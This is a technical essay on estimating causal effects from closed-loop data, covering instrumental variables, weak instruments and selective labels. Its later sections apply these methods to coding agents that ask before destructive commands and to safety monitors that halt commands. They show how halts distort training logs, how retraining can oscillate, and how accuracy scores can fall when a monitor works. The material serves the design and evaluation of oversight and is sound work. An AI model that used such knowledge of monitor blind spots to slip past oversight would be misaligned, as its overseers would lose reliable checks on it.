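In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) explains the idea using daily prices and sales of whiting at the Fulton Fish Market in New York. An analyst might want to know how much less people buy when the price rises. But the price also responds to how much people want to buy, so the market is a closed loop and its data have the same problem as the thermostat's log. A line fitted to quantity against price gives a weighted average of the buyers' response and the sellers' response.

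Storms at sea make whiting harder to catch, which raises the price, but they probably don't change how much fish people on land want at a given price. After stormy weather, the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher and the logarithm of the quantity was 0.36 lower. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives about −1.1, so a 1% rise in price cut sales by about 1.1%.

An instrument must shift the action (relevance), be unrelated to the unrecorded influences on the outcome (independence), and affect the outcome only through the action (the exclusion restriction). An analyst can check relevance in the data. Judging the other two depends mostly on knowing where the instrument came from and what else it does. Imbens calls the exclusion restriction the most critical condition and usually the most controversial.

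For a linear system y = Gu + v with an instrument z, taking the covariance of both sides with z gives

Cov(y, z) = G × Cov(u, z) + Cov(v, z)

Exclusion is the reason z has no term of its own in the equation for y. Independence makes the last covariance zero, and relevance allows the division:

G = Cov(y, z) / Cov(u, z)

Fitting a line by ordinary least squares amounts to using u as its own instrument. This leaves the term Cov(v, u) in the equation, and that term is not zero when the controller reacts to v.

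If the instrument has only two values, each covariance is a difference between two group averages multiplied by the same factor, which cancels:

G = (difference in average outcome) / (difference in average action)

Imbens applies this ratio to an experiment in which researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging flu vaccination. The letter raised the share of patients vaccinated from 18.9% to 30.8%, and flu-related hospitalisations fell from 9.3% to 7.8%. The ratio gives an estimate of about 12.5 hospitalisations prevented by vaccination per 100 patients, whereas a direct comparison shows a rate of 8.5% in both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. The estimate has a standard error of 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The letter may also have prompted physicians to take other precautions, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

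### The reference signal as an instrument

In the heated house, the natural instrument is the outside signal r from the dial. It changes the heating, it is independent of the weather, and it warms the house only through the boiler. From the earlier equations, u = S(r − Fv) and y = S(Gr + v), so

Cov(y, r) / Cov(u, r) = S G Var(r) / (S Var(r)) = G

With G = 2 and an outside signal as strong as the disturbances, spectral analysis gave 1.2. Using the outside signal as an instrument gives 2, without using the controller or a noise model. The two-stage method also gives 2 in this simple case.

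A model with more unknowns needs more instruments. Suppose the house follows y(t) + a y(t−1) = b u(t−1) + w(t), where the disturbance w can linger from one hour to the next. The analyst then chooses a and b so that

average of r(t−1) × [y(t) + a y(t−1) − b u(t−1)] = 0

average of r(t−2) × [y(t) + a y(t−1) − b u(t−1)] = 0

The expression in brackets is the disturbance, and these equations require it to be uncorrelated with the last two dial settings. In general, a model with n past outputs and n past inputs needs 2n delayed values of the reference signal, as *Closed-Loop System Identification with Modifications of the Instrumental Variable Method* (Atanasov and Ichtev, 2010) explains.

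Atanasov and Ichtev simulated a small closed loop with lingering noise, using 150 runs of 1,000 readings at each noise level. One coefficient had a true value of −0.5866, and the average estimates were:

| Noise relative to signal | Ordinary least squares | Delayed reference values as instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | −0.5965 | −0.5869 |
| 10% | −0.6108 | −0.5862 |
| 15% | −0.6376 | −0.5870 |

At the highest noise level, estimates from the two methods varied about equally between runs, so the instruments removed the bias with almost no loss of precision.

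Other instruments can give more precise estimates. Gilson and Van den Hof (2005), in *Instrumental variable methods for closed-loop system identification*, put several of these methods, which differ in their instruments and data filters, into one framework. The version with the smallest variance requires exact knowledge of the noise model. A wrong noise model is less harmful here than in direct identification, where it causes bias. Gilson, Garnier and Van den Hof, in *Instrumental variable methods for continuous-time model identification in closed-loop*, show that the choice of instruments and filter affects the variance, but the estimate generally stays consistent as long as the instruments come from the reference signal.

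The best instruments are the parts of the recorded heating and temperature that the dial caused, filtered to allow for the noise. An analyst can approximate them by fitting a rough model, using it to simulate the house without noise, and using the simulated signals as instruments in a second fit. Even if the rough model is biased, its simulated signals depend only on the dial, so its errors make the second fit less precise but don't bias it.

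In 200 simulated runs with noise as strong as the signal, Gilson and colleagues found two versions of this procedure more accurate than a basic method that used the reference signal and its derivatives. In Atanasov and Ichtev's simulation, similar procedures did slightly worse than plain delayed values. They attribute this partly to the poor first fit. *Optimal instrumental variable method for closed-loop identification* extends the theory to several common model structures, with separate versions for known and unknown controllers.

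### When a valid instrument measures the wrong cases

Suppose a developer randomly gives half of all sessions a prompt variant that tells the agent to check with the user more often. Its effect on the running example is:

| | Standard prompt | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks in hazardous cases | 90% | 95% |
| Agent asks in benign cases | 10% | 60% |
| Agent asks overall | 26% | 67% |
| Overall harm rate | 2.10% | 1.95% |

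Assume that the variant changes nothing except how often the agent asks. It then meets all three conditions, and the ratio is

(1.95 − 2.10) / (0.67 − 0.26) = −0.37 percentage points

The true average effect of asking is a drop of 3.0 percentage points, from 4.8% to 1.8%. The estimate is about eight times too small, and more data would make it more precise without correcting the error.

This is because the variant mostly affected cases where asking makes no difference. In 10,000 cases, it would make the agent ask in 100 more hazardous cases and 4,000 more benign ones. Each extra question lowers the risk by 15 points in a hazardous case and by nothing in a benign one, so the average reduction over the 4,100 cases is 100 × 15 / 4,100, or 0.37 points.

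In general, write P(s) for the share of cases in situation s, Δ(s) for how much the instrument raises the probability of asking there, and τ(s) for the effect of asking there. Then

ratio = Σ P(s) Δ(s) τ(s) / Σ P(s) Δ(s)

This is an average effect that gives more weight to situations where the instrument changes behaviour more often. Economists call it a local average treatment effect, and they call the people or cases that the instrument moves compliers. If τ is the same in every situation, it comes outside the sums and the rest cancels, leaving τ. This is true of the linear house, so it doesn't matter on which days somebody turned the dial. The theorems on instruments in control engineering assume constant effects, so the weighting problem does not appear in them.

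Another valid instrument can err in the opposite direction. Suppose a different variant makes the agent ask in every hazardous case and doesn't change its behaviour in benign cases. Asking rises from 26% to 28% and harm falls from 2.10% to 1.80%, so the ratio is −15 points, five times the true average. The two instruments give estimates of −0.37 and −15 points even though both are valid, so comparing them, as economists often do to detect an invalid instrument, would wrongly suggest that one is invalid.

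Rare harms make the problem worse because the effect is concentrated in a few cases, while instruments tend to move typical ones. With the first variant, an analyst would need about 141,000 sessions for the fall in harm to be twice its standard error. If 2% of cases were hazardous instead of 20%, the analyst would need nearly 8 million sessions, and only one in 491 cases moved by the variant would be hazardous.

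The data limit the overall average effect to between −26 and +33 points. Under the standard prompt, the agent still asks a question in 26% of cases, and we don't know what would have happened if it had proceeded. The outcome of asking is likewise unknown for the 33% of cases in which the agent doesn't ask under the variant. The limits come from assuming the best and worst possible values for these unknown outcomes. Imbens reports a similarly wide range for the flu experiment, from −24 to +64 points.

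These results also need a fourth condition, monotonicity: the instrument never pushes the action in the opposite direction. Suppose a longer list of things to ask about distracts the agent from some real hazards, so that asking rises to 60% in benign cases but falls from 90% to 85% in hazardous ones. Harm would then rise from 2.10% to 2.25% while asking overall rises from 26% to 65%. The ratio of the change in harm to the change in asking would be +0.38 points, which would make asking look harmful even though it never causes harm.

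Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, report a common objection in medicine, that the effect applies to an unknown subset of patients and many studies don't estimate the size of that subset. The objection is weaker for an AI agent, because a developer can run both prompts on stored text and record where the agent's behaviour changes. This would show that the first variant mainly adds questions where the text contains no sign of danger. Comparing the two groups directly is also still useful, since it correctly shows that adopting the variant would lower harm by 0.15 points and needs only the random assignment. The error is to divide that figure by 0.41 and treat the result as the effect of asking in general, as someone training a harm predictor might do.

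### Weak instruments

The second variant changes the action in the cases that matter, but it raises the asking rate by only 2 points. In a log of limited size, one group will by chance contain more hazardous cases than the other. An excess of one percentage point would change the asking rate by at least 0.8 points, which is large compared with the variant's own effect. The instrument is then correlated with the hazard in that log, and dividing by the variant's small effect on asking magnifies the error. Economists call an instrument weak if its effect on the action is small compared with chance variation.

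The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic, which is the square of the ratio of the instrument's estimated effect on the action to its standard error. With 10,000 sessions, F would be about 2,000 for the first variant and about 5 for the second. The strong instrument therefore provides evidence mostly about benign cases, and the one that changes the action only in hazardous cases is weak. An instrument that often changes behaviour can have a high F statistic even if it rarely does so where people are in danger.

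Many researchers trust their confidence intervals if F exceeds 10, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still gives this as a rule of thumb. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) shows that with one instrument this rule produces too many false positives. Keeping them to at most 5%, however strong the hidden influences are, requires an F above 104.7. If the threshold stays at 10, the estimate must be at least 3.43 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. Lee and colleagues re-examined 57 papers in the *American Economic Review* and found that at least half of the results that had passed the conventional tests lost statistical significance under these stricter rules. Almost four-fifths of the original results stayed significant under a more flexible rule, which adjusts the required number of standard errors to the F statistic. The second variant would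 need about 206,000 sessions to reach an F of 104.7.

Anderson and Rubin published a test in 1949 that stays valid however weak the instrument is. For each possible effect of asking, the analyst subtracts that effect from the outcome wherever the agent asked, then checks whether the two groups still differ. The confidence interval contains every effect for which the groups don't differ. With a weak instrument, the interval may be very wide or even unbounded, which is the correct result. Lee and colleagues found this test reported for less than 3% of the estimates they examined.

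### Candidate instruments in deployment logs

Dividing by a small shift in the action also magnifies the error from a violation of the exclusion restriction. If an instrument changes harm by 0.1 percentage points through some route other than asking, and raises asking by 2 percentage points, the estimate is wrong by 5 percentage points.

Even a randomly assigned prompt variant can affect harm in ways other than changing whether the agent asks. The first variant more than doubles the number of questions, so users may read each one less carefully. If this raised the harm rate after asking in hazardous cases from 5% to just 5.8%, harm would be 2.10% under both prompts and the estimated effect of asking would be zero. A variant can also change how clearly the agent words its questions, or lead it to make backups.

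Staged rollouts give an update to some accounts before others. If software picks the accounts at random, the rollout is a random assignment, although the analyst has to treat accounts, not sessions, as the independent units. Sessions are grouped by account as patients are grouped by physician, and Imbens notes that ignoring the grouping by physician makes standard errors too small. Companies may instead begin with employees, volunteers or one region, and those users may have better backups or less valuable files than other users. Users who know they have a new version may also watch it more closely.

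*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studies the adoption of Claude Code on GitHub. It names regional rollouts, price changes and eligibility cut-offs as variation that could support a causal claim, but does not carry out that analysis. These events could help measure the effect of using the agent at all, but they would reveal little about the effect of asking, because a lower price also changes who uses the agent and for what.

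Random assignment to a model version satisfies independence and allows a fair comparison of the versions. It is a poor instrument for a single action because a new version also changes other behavior. In the running example, suppose a new version asks as often as the first prompt variant but also saves its own work more reliably, which lowers the share of hazardous cases from 20% to 15%. The ratio becomes −0.99 points instead of −0.37, and most of that comes from better saving. A developer could remove the effect of better saving by letting the old version run the session and randomly assigning a version only when a destructive command is about to run, although the versions could still differ in how well they word a question.

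When servers are overloaded, software may send a request to a fallback model. The overload may be unrelated to any one user's files, but it often occurs at busy times of day, when users may be hurried and colleagues may be editing the same project. Slow responses can also make people approve commands without reading them. The fallback is often a smaller model, which may ask more often about harmless commands but miss some hazards, so monotonicity is doubtful too.

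Independence fails if the software chooses a model based on the request. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that a system may route harder queries to larger models, which can make the larger models look worse in the log. They consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for this. An analyst who wants to use fallback as an instrument therefore needs to know the routing rule and should exclude any switch that depended on the length or difficulty of the session.

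#### Using the response the agent didn't give

In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) describe a change of system prompt as a possible instrument for a feature of a chatbot's replies, such as friendliness. They note that the change raises friendliness on average but not in every reply. Their method instead uses the randomness within each reply. For every response a user received, the developer also logs an alternative the system could have given, and the relative probability of the two. Each pair is an experiment on one person, which they call a micro experiment.

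In the running example, suppose the agent drafts two responses from the same text and the software carries out one of them at random. The drafts differ in 18% of cases, because the chance that one asks and the other proceeds is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 in both hazardous and benign cases. Among the resulting 1,800 pairs, 900 lead to a question and 900 to the command:

| Action carried out | Hazardous | Benign | Harms | Harm rate |
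|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 180 | 720 | 16.2 | 1.8% |
| Proceeded | 180 | 720 | 43.2 | 4.8% |

These are the true rates, and the calculation uses neither the hazard nor any large weights. But they match the overall rates only because the agent is equally uncertain in hazardous and benign cases. The updated agent, which asks in half of hazardous cases, would produce differing drafts in 50% of those and 18% of benign ones, so the estimated effect would be −6.1 points instead of −3.0. This estimate, too, is an average over only the cases in which the agent might have done either thing. Athey and colleagues similarly note, in the case of content, that their estimate measures the effect of friendlier replies as the system actually writes them, including anything else that tends to come with friendliness.

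The second draft doubles the compute needed to generate responses, but a developer can produce it later and for only a sample of cases. It has to start before the agent's hidden reasoning, as does resampling for propensities.

### Reviewers who disagree

Resampling doesn't work for human approvals. But if several reviewers share the work and differ in strictness, which reviewer gets a case can serve as an instrument. The assignment is independent of the hazard if software sends each case to a reviewer at random, but not if specialists get the difficult cases or night-shift reviewers see different customers.

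*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) studies this situation for loans and bail, where an outcome exists only if somebody approved the loan or released the defendant. The exclusion restriction holds automatically there, because the decision-maker affects only whether the outcome becomes visible. But a careful reviewer of an agent's commands may also edit a command before approving it or warn the user to make a copy, which changes the harm rate of approved commands.

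Suppose reviewers can only approve or refuse, and the agent proposes the destructive command in every case of the running example. The analyst wants to know what the harm rate would be if every command ran. That rate is 4.8%.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves benign commands | 95% | 80% |
| Approves hazardous commands | 50% | 10% |
| Approves overall | 86% | 66% |
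| Harms per 100 commands reviewed | 2.76 | 1.04 |

If each reviewer handles half the cases, 2.5% of approved commands cause harm, which is too low because both reviewers refuse many of the dangerous ones. With Y equal to 1 for harm, D equal to 1 for approval, Z for the reviewer and X for the recorded features, Chen and colleagues estimate the harm rate as

P(harm | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

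With two reviewers and no recorded features, this is (2.76 − 1.04) / (86 − 66) = 8.6%. That is the harm rate among the 20 of every 100 commands that the lenient reviewer approves and the strict one would refuse. Eight of those 20 are hazardous, a much larger share than among all commands.

Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct if and only if the reviewers' tendency to disagree is uncorrelated with the hidden part of the risk. The condition holds, for example, if the record contains everything needed to predict the outcome, or if hidden information changes every reviewer's probability of approval by the same amount. If the strict reviewer approved 80% of benign commands and 35% of hazardous ones, the gap between reviewers would be 15 points for both, and the formula would give exactly 4.8%. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many applications. Safety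 reviewers are likely to violate it, since a skilled reviewer differs from a careless one mainly in recognising hazards.

Without that condition, the data only limit the harm rate to a range. The lenient reviewer's cases produced 2.76 harms per 100 commands, and the 14 refused commands could have produced between none and 14 more, so the rate must lie between 2.8% and 16.8%. The strict reviewer's cases give a range of 1.0% to 35.0%, which is wider at both ends and so doesn't narrow the first. Chen and colleagues take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all decision-makers, and prove that no narrower range follows from the same assumptions. Here, the resulting range of 2.8% to 16.8% excludes the 2.5% from the approved commands but includes both 4.8% and 8.6%.

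The range can be no wider than the share of commands that the most lenient reviewer refuses. To narrow the range to 2 percentage points this way, a company would need a reviewer who approves 98% of commands, including many of the dangerous ones. This would cause as much harm as a deliberate experiment, although some companies may already be suffering that harm because their reviewers are careless.

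A developer can still train a predictor when only a range is known. Chen and colleagues choose the predictor whose worst-case error within that range is lowest. They tested this on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment records, simulating ten decision-makers and hiding the outcomes of the loans those decision-makers refused. Across 50 repetitions, the advantage over training only on approved loans grew as hidden information influenced the decisions more. The range-based method did better than the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, probably because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another. The simulation assigned cases at random and let decision-makers affect outcomes only through their decisions. The method needs both conditions, and the simulation did not test whether real reviewers meet them.

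## What happens when the monitor's own interventions enter the logs?

A monitor that can halt commands is a second controller in the loop, alongside the agent. It reacts to each situation, its halts change what happens next, and the results enter the log that developers use to train its successor. A harm predictor fitted to that log can learn patterns that reflect the old monitor's behavior, as well as the agent's, rather than how the world works.

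Suppose the coding agent's monitor can detect whether a case is hazardous, and halts 80% of the hazardous commands that the agent tries to run without asking. The agent tries 200 such commands in 10,000 cases. The monitor halts 160, the other 40 run, and eight of those cause harm. Without the monitor, all 200 would have run and 40 would have caused harm, so the monitor prevented 32 harms.

### What to write down for a halted command

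The software has to record an outcome for the 160 halted commands, and because nothing bad happened, the obvious entry is "no harm". The log then contains eight harms in the 200 hazardous cases where the agent proceeded, a rate of 4%, compared with 5% in hazardous cases where it asked. A monitor retrained on this log wrongly ranks proceeding as safer than asking, even though the hazard is among its inputs. If an operator relied on that ranking and removed the halts, the agent would proceed in all 2,000 hazardous cases and cause 400 harms, compared with 100 if it always asked.

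A developer might instead count every halt as an averted harm. The estimated harm rate is then 84%, more than four times the true rate. Every needless halt also counts as a success, so the developer can never tell from the log that the monitor halts too much.

| Entry for a halted command | Cases kept | Recorded harms | Harm rate for proceeding in a hazardous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No harm" | 200 | 8 | 4% |
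| "Harm" | 200 | 168 | 84% |
| None (the analyst drops the case) | 40 | 8 | 20% |

Dropping the halted cases gives the true rate of 20% only because the monitor halted hazardous commands at random. Suppose instead that half of the 200 commands would do harm 35% of the time and the other half 5%, and that the monitor can tell them apart by checking the project's files, which the log doesn't store. If it halts all 100 of the riskier commands and 60 of the others, the remaining 40 cause two harms. The analyst who drops the halted cases gets a rate of 5%, which makes proceeding look exactly as safe as asking. The analyst can drop halted cases without biasing the estimate only if the decision to halt depended on nothing but recorded features and chance. If the monitor halts every hazardous command, the analyst has no cases left to count.

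### Retraining in circles

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when developers keep replacing a risk score with a new one fitted to the latest data. To illustrate the danger, the paper describes risk assessments that persuade most people to get vaccinated against influenza. Influenza then becomes rarer, and a score fitted to the new data makes the vaccine seem unnecessary for everyone.

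It has been proved that, if a higher score always leads to a stronger intervention, successive scores can either settle on one value or end up alternating between two. Exactly one score correctly predicts the risk that remains after people act on it. If, near that score, a one-point increase lowers the resulting risk by a point or more, successive scores never settle there unless they start there.

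Scores that settle down can still mislead. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. If a score of 30% brings half the full treatment, the patient's risk will be 30%, and later scores will stay there. If the first score is the correct untreated risk of 50%, the next scores are 17%, 39%, 24% and so on, approaching 30%. The final score is accurate for the treatment the patient receives, but it hides the 50% risk without treatment.

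A monitor with an alarm threshold reacts more abruptly. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the log counts halts as "no harm". The first monitor estimates a 20% risk and halts most hazardous commands, which lowers the recorded rate to 4%. The second monitor, trained on that log, estimates 4% and halts nothing, so the next log shows 20% again and the third monitor behaves like the first. Harms from these commands alternate between eight and 40 per 10,000 cases, even though each monitor fits its training log perfectly. Liley and colleagues' theorem assumes smooth responses, so it does not cover this calculated example.

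### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. The court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have chosen them using information that never reached the file. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to compare a predictive model with human judges despite these problems.

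A model trained on released defendants estimates the risk of people a judge considered safe enough to release. It learns P(Y | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is the recorded features, and D = 1 means the judge released the defendant.

Halted commands are similar, except that the log may well contain later events, because the agent tried another command or the user ran the original one by hand. Those events are outcomes of halting, so an analyst who records them under "proceeded" attributes them to the wrong action.

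#### Filling in the labels that experts agree on

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that the standard corrections fail when some cases can never be labelled. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so reweighting the data cannot represent them. They propose using the experts' judgement for such cases. An analyst first fits a model of the human decisions, which are always on record. If the estimated chance that the experts would allow an outcome to be observed is below a small threshold, such as 5%, the analyst uses the experts' prediction in place of the missing outcome. Weighting then corrects for the uneven selection of the other cases.

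De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers decide which calls to investigate, and the data show whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only if workers investigated the call. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were rarely near-unanimous in dismissing a call. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many calls consistently and correctly. A model trained only on investigated calls made serious errors, which showed up only when the test data included the dismissed calls.

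The experiment doesn't test the main assumption, that consistent experts are correct, because the altered data made the workers right by construction. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the method neither solves nor worsens the problem of information that only the humans had.

For an agent's log, the method makes sense where skilled reviewers always refuse a certain kind of command, but not where the monitor does the refusing, since a fixed rule is consistent whether or not it is right. The substituted label also records the reviewers' judgment rather than how often the commands cause harm. If an analyst marked all 160 halted commands as harmful because every reviewer would have refused them, the calculated harm rate would again be 84%. This would rank the two actions correctly but give the wrong probability of harm.

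#### When retraining locks in a mistake

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly things can go when a lender keeps retraining on accepted applicants only. In their example 90% of applicants have a feature x = −1, the other 10% have x = 1, and all of them repay. The model estimates the probability of repayment as

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

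where θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum B. The lender accepts anyone whose estimate is at least one half.

If everyone's repayment were recorded, the best fit would be θ = 0, which accepts everybody. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only applicants with x = 1 and observes that they all repay. The larger θ is, the better the model fits those applicants, so retraining pushes θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the rejected 90% a repayment probability of 0.7%, although all of them would repay. No later data will correct this estimate. The example is extreme, and the model is too simple to represent the truth even with full data, but it shows that missing labels are enough to cause this failure even when predictions don't influence anyone's behaviour.

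The same mechanism biases a monitor towards false alarms if developers drop the halted cases from the training data. When the monitor mistakes a dangerous command for a safe one, the command runs and the log records the harm, but when it mistakes a harmless command for a dangerous one, it halts the command every time and the log never contains evidence of the mistake. Recording halts as "no harm" creates the opposite bias, because it labels commands that the monitor was right to halt as harmless.

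Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy keeps the rejected applicants in the training data. For each one, it calculates a range for the probability of repayment from the rates observed among similar accepted applicants, assuming that the probability changes by at most L per unit of difference in features. It then chooses the model that performs best when the missing labels are as unfavourable as those ranges allow. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that repeated retraining keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that full labels would have produced.

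In a simulation based on real credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the range for rejected applicants narrowed to about eight percentage points. The method came closer to the full-label model than any competing method did. A doubly robust estimator diverged, and Valdrighi and colleagues suspect that its assumptions fail when a fixed threshold determines every decision.

The weak point is L, which cannot be estimated from accepted cases alone. In one version of the experiment, it was estimated from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The assumption behind L is also much less plausible for commands than for credit scores, because two commands that differ by one character can delete completely different files.

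### When acting on a forecast changes the result

Selective labels hide outcomes, and a forecast can also alter the outcomes that people observe. In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) proves three theorems about this effect in financial markets. Schmitt compares a forecaster's error on passive data, when nobody acts on its forecasts, with its error in deployment, when its forecasts drive trades. For a monitor, passive data come from a trial period in which it silently scores commands and halts none.

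The simplest model is

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

where H is the history so far, A the action that the forecast triggers, Y the next outcome and ε noise. In passive data A is always zero, so β has no effect on anything in the record. In deployment β matters a great deal. Suppose that μ(H) = H, that H has mean zero and variance 1, and that traders act in proportion to the forecast, so A = H. The forecast H then has an average squared error of β² on top of the noise. That is 0 if β = 0 and 1 if β = −1, and no quantity of passive data can tell these two worlds apart. The silent trial has the same gap as the log of an agent that never proceeds.

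The second theorem concerns choosing between forecasters. Let each forecaster predict cH for some c between 0 and 1, and let trading push the outcome the other way, so that

Y = H − γαcH + ε

where γ is the strength of the push and α measures how widely traders use the forecast. On passive data, c = 1 is best. Leaving out the noise, the average squared error in deployment is (c(1 + γα) − 1)², which gives:

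| Strength of feedback, γα | Error with c = 1 | Error with c = 0.25 | Error with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (passive) | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1.35 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 1 |

Above 0.6, the cautious forecaster with c = 0.25 beats the forecaster that scored best on passive data. Above 1, even a forecaster that always predicts zero beats that passive-data winner. Similarly, a developer who picks the monitor with the best score in a silent trial could end up with one that does worse than the alternatives in deployment, if halts strongly affect outcomes.

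Schmitt's third theorem gives a positive result. If something random or otherwise independent of the noise moves the actions, ordinary regression recovers β, and the error in the estimated deployment risk shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of observations. Halving the theorem's measure of how much the actions varied doubles the bound on the error in the fitted outcomes, so the analyst needs four times as much data to compensate. This need for variation is another form of the control engineers' excitation requirement.

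Passive tests are still useful when feedback is weak. Schmitt shows that the gap between passive and deployment error is at most the product of three quantities: how sensitive the error measure is to the outcome, how far an action of a given size moves the outcome, and how large the actions typically are. Because this bound concerns averages, it can be falsely reassuring. The monitor in the running example halts only 1.6% of all cases, so its average error can barely change, but it cuts the recorded harm rate of hazardous commands to a fifth.

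All three theorems concern one-step-ahead error, and the results above that have formulas assume linear feedback. They apply to an agent's monitor by analogy.

### Accuracy after deployment

Developers often check a deployed monitor by testing whether it still separates harmful cases from harmless ones, but medical research has found that this check can mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves the treatment for patients likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped.

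In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours and a 50% chance with radiotherapy or 30% without it. When everyone is treated, the model's AUROC is 0.60. When the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, 20 more of every 100 of them die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.70 because withholding treatment causes more of the deaths the model predicted.

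van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUROC. The opposite case also occurs, in which a model prevents the outcomes it predicts and therefore looks inaccurate. If people intervene on high predicted risk, and nobody intervened before, a rise in AUROC is a sign of harm and a fall is a sign of benefit.

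A safety monitor is usually in that position. The running example gives these results for the 7,400 cases in which the agent proceeds, when the monitor flags every hazardous command and halts 80% of them:

| Effect of a halt | Harms | The monitor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the monitor only watches | 112 | 0.67 |
| It prevents the harm | 80 | 0.54 |
| It leaves work half finished and causes harm 30% of the time | 128 | 0.71 |

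The monitor gets its lowest score when it prevents the most harm. If it successfully halted every hazardous command, its AUROC would be 0.49, slightly below chance, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would withdraw it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a poor score after deployment can mean that a model works badly in a new place, or that staff acted on its warnings in time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* likewise warns that successful interventions can look like a model's errors. Outsiders can't always tell which explanation is right. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

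Checking calibration, for example whether 20% of the cases with a forecast of 20% end in harm, doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then using it either changed no decisions or changed them only where the treatment has no effect. So if a monitor that forecasts what will happen stays calibrated after it starts halting commands, the halts had no effect on harm.

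A monitor that estimates what a command would do if it ran can still be useful despite this result. Its 20% estimate stays correct for the 40 hazardous commands that run, and it can prevent harm by halting the rest. Developers therefore need to test such a monitor on commands that ran and account for how those commands were selected.

The most direct test is to count harms instead of measuring accuracy. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen groups of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. A company could similarly switch on a monitor's halts for randomly chosen customers. In the running example, it would see harms fall from 112 to 80, a drop that the AUROC does not reflect. Comparing the months before and after launch is a weaker test, because other things also change over time.

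### Keeping the log usable

The easiest remedy is to keep better logs. For each decision, the log should record what the agent proposed, the monitor's score and version, how likely the monitor was to halt, what the software actually carried out, and what happened. The outcome of proceeding needs a third value, "unknown", for commands that never ran.

With these entries, an analyst can correct for both controllers even when the log omits the hazard. A hazardous command runs only if the agent proposes it, with probability 0.1, and the monitor lets it through, with probability 0.2, so each such case gets a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50. The eight harms then count as 400, the 72 harms in benign cases count as 80 as before, and the estimate for always proceeding is 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%, which is correct. The estimate is less precise than it would be without the monitor, with a 95% confidence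 interval of about 2.0% to 7.6% instead of 3.6% to 6.0%. If the monitor halts every command above a fixed threshold, those commands have zero probability of running, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

#### Letting some cases through

A developer can observe the missing outcomes by switching off the monitor's halts in a random share of sessions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call such a group a holdout set and propose one for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps prevent. Doctors would treat women in the holdout set according to ordinary good practice, without the score, and researchers would fit the next version of the score only to data from those women. Women who received a score but went untreated are not an adequate substitute, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them.

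Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a useful score from a holdout set of people, though it seems unethical, is often better than the alternative. A holdout set limits the harm to the people in it, whereas a score corrupted by its own effects misleads everyone's doctors. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of N. At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large has 100 times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person.

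If a company switched off the halts in 5% of 100,000 cases, about 100 hazardous commands would run in the holdout set. They would cause 20 harms, 16 more than with the monitor on. The company could then estimate the 20% harm rate with a standard error of four percentage points. In the other cases the monitor would still prevent 304 harms. But a holdout removes only the monitor's influence from the data. The agent still decides when to ask, so if the log omits the hazard, the holdout set will show the original misleading rates of 3.8% for asking and 1.5% for proceeding.

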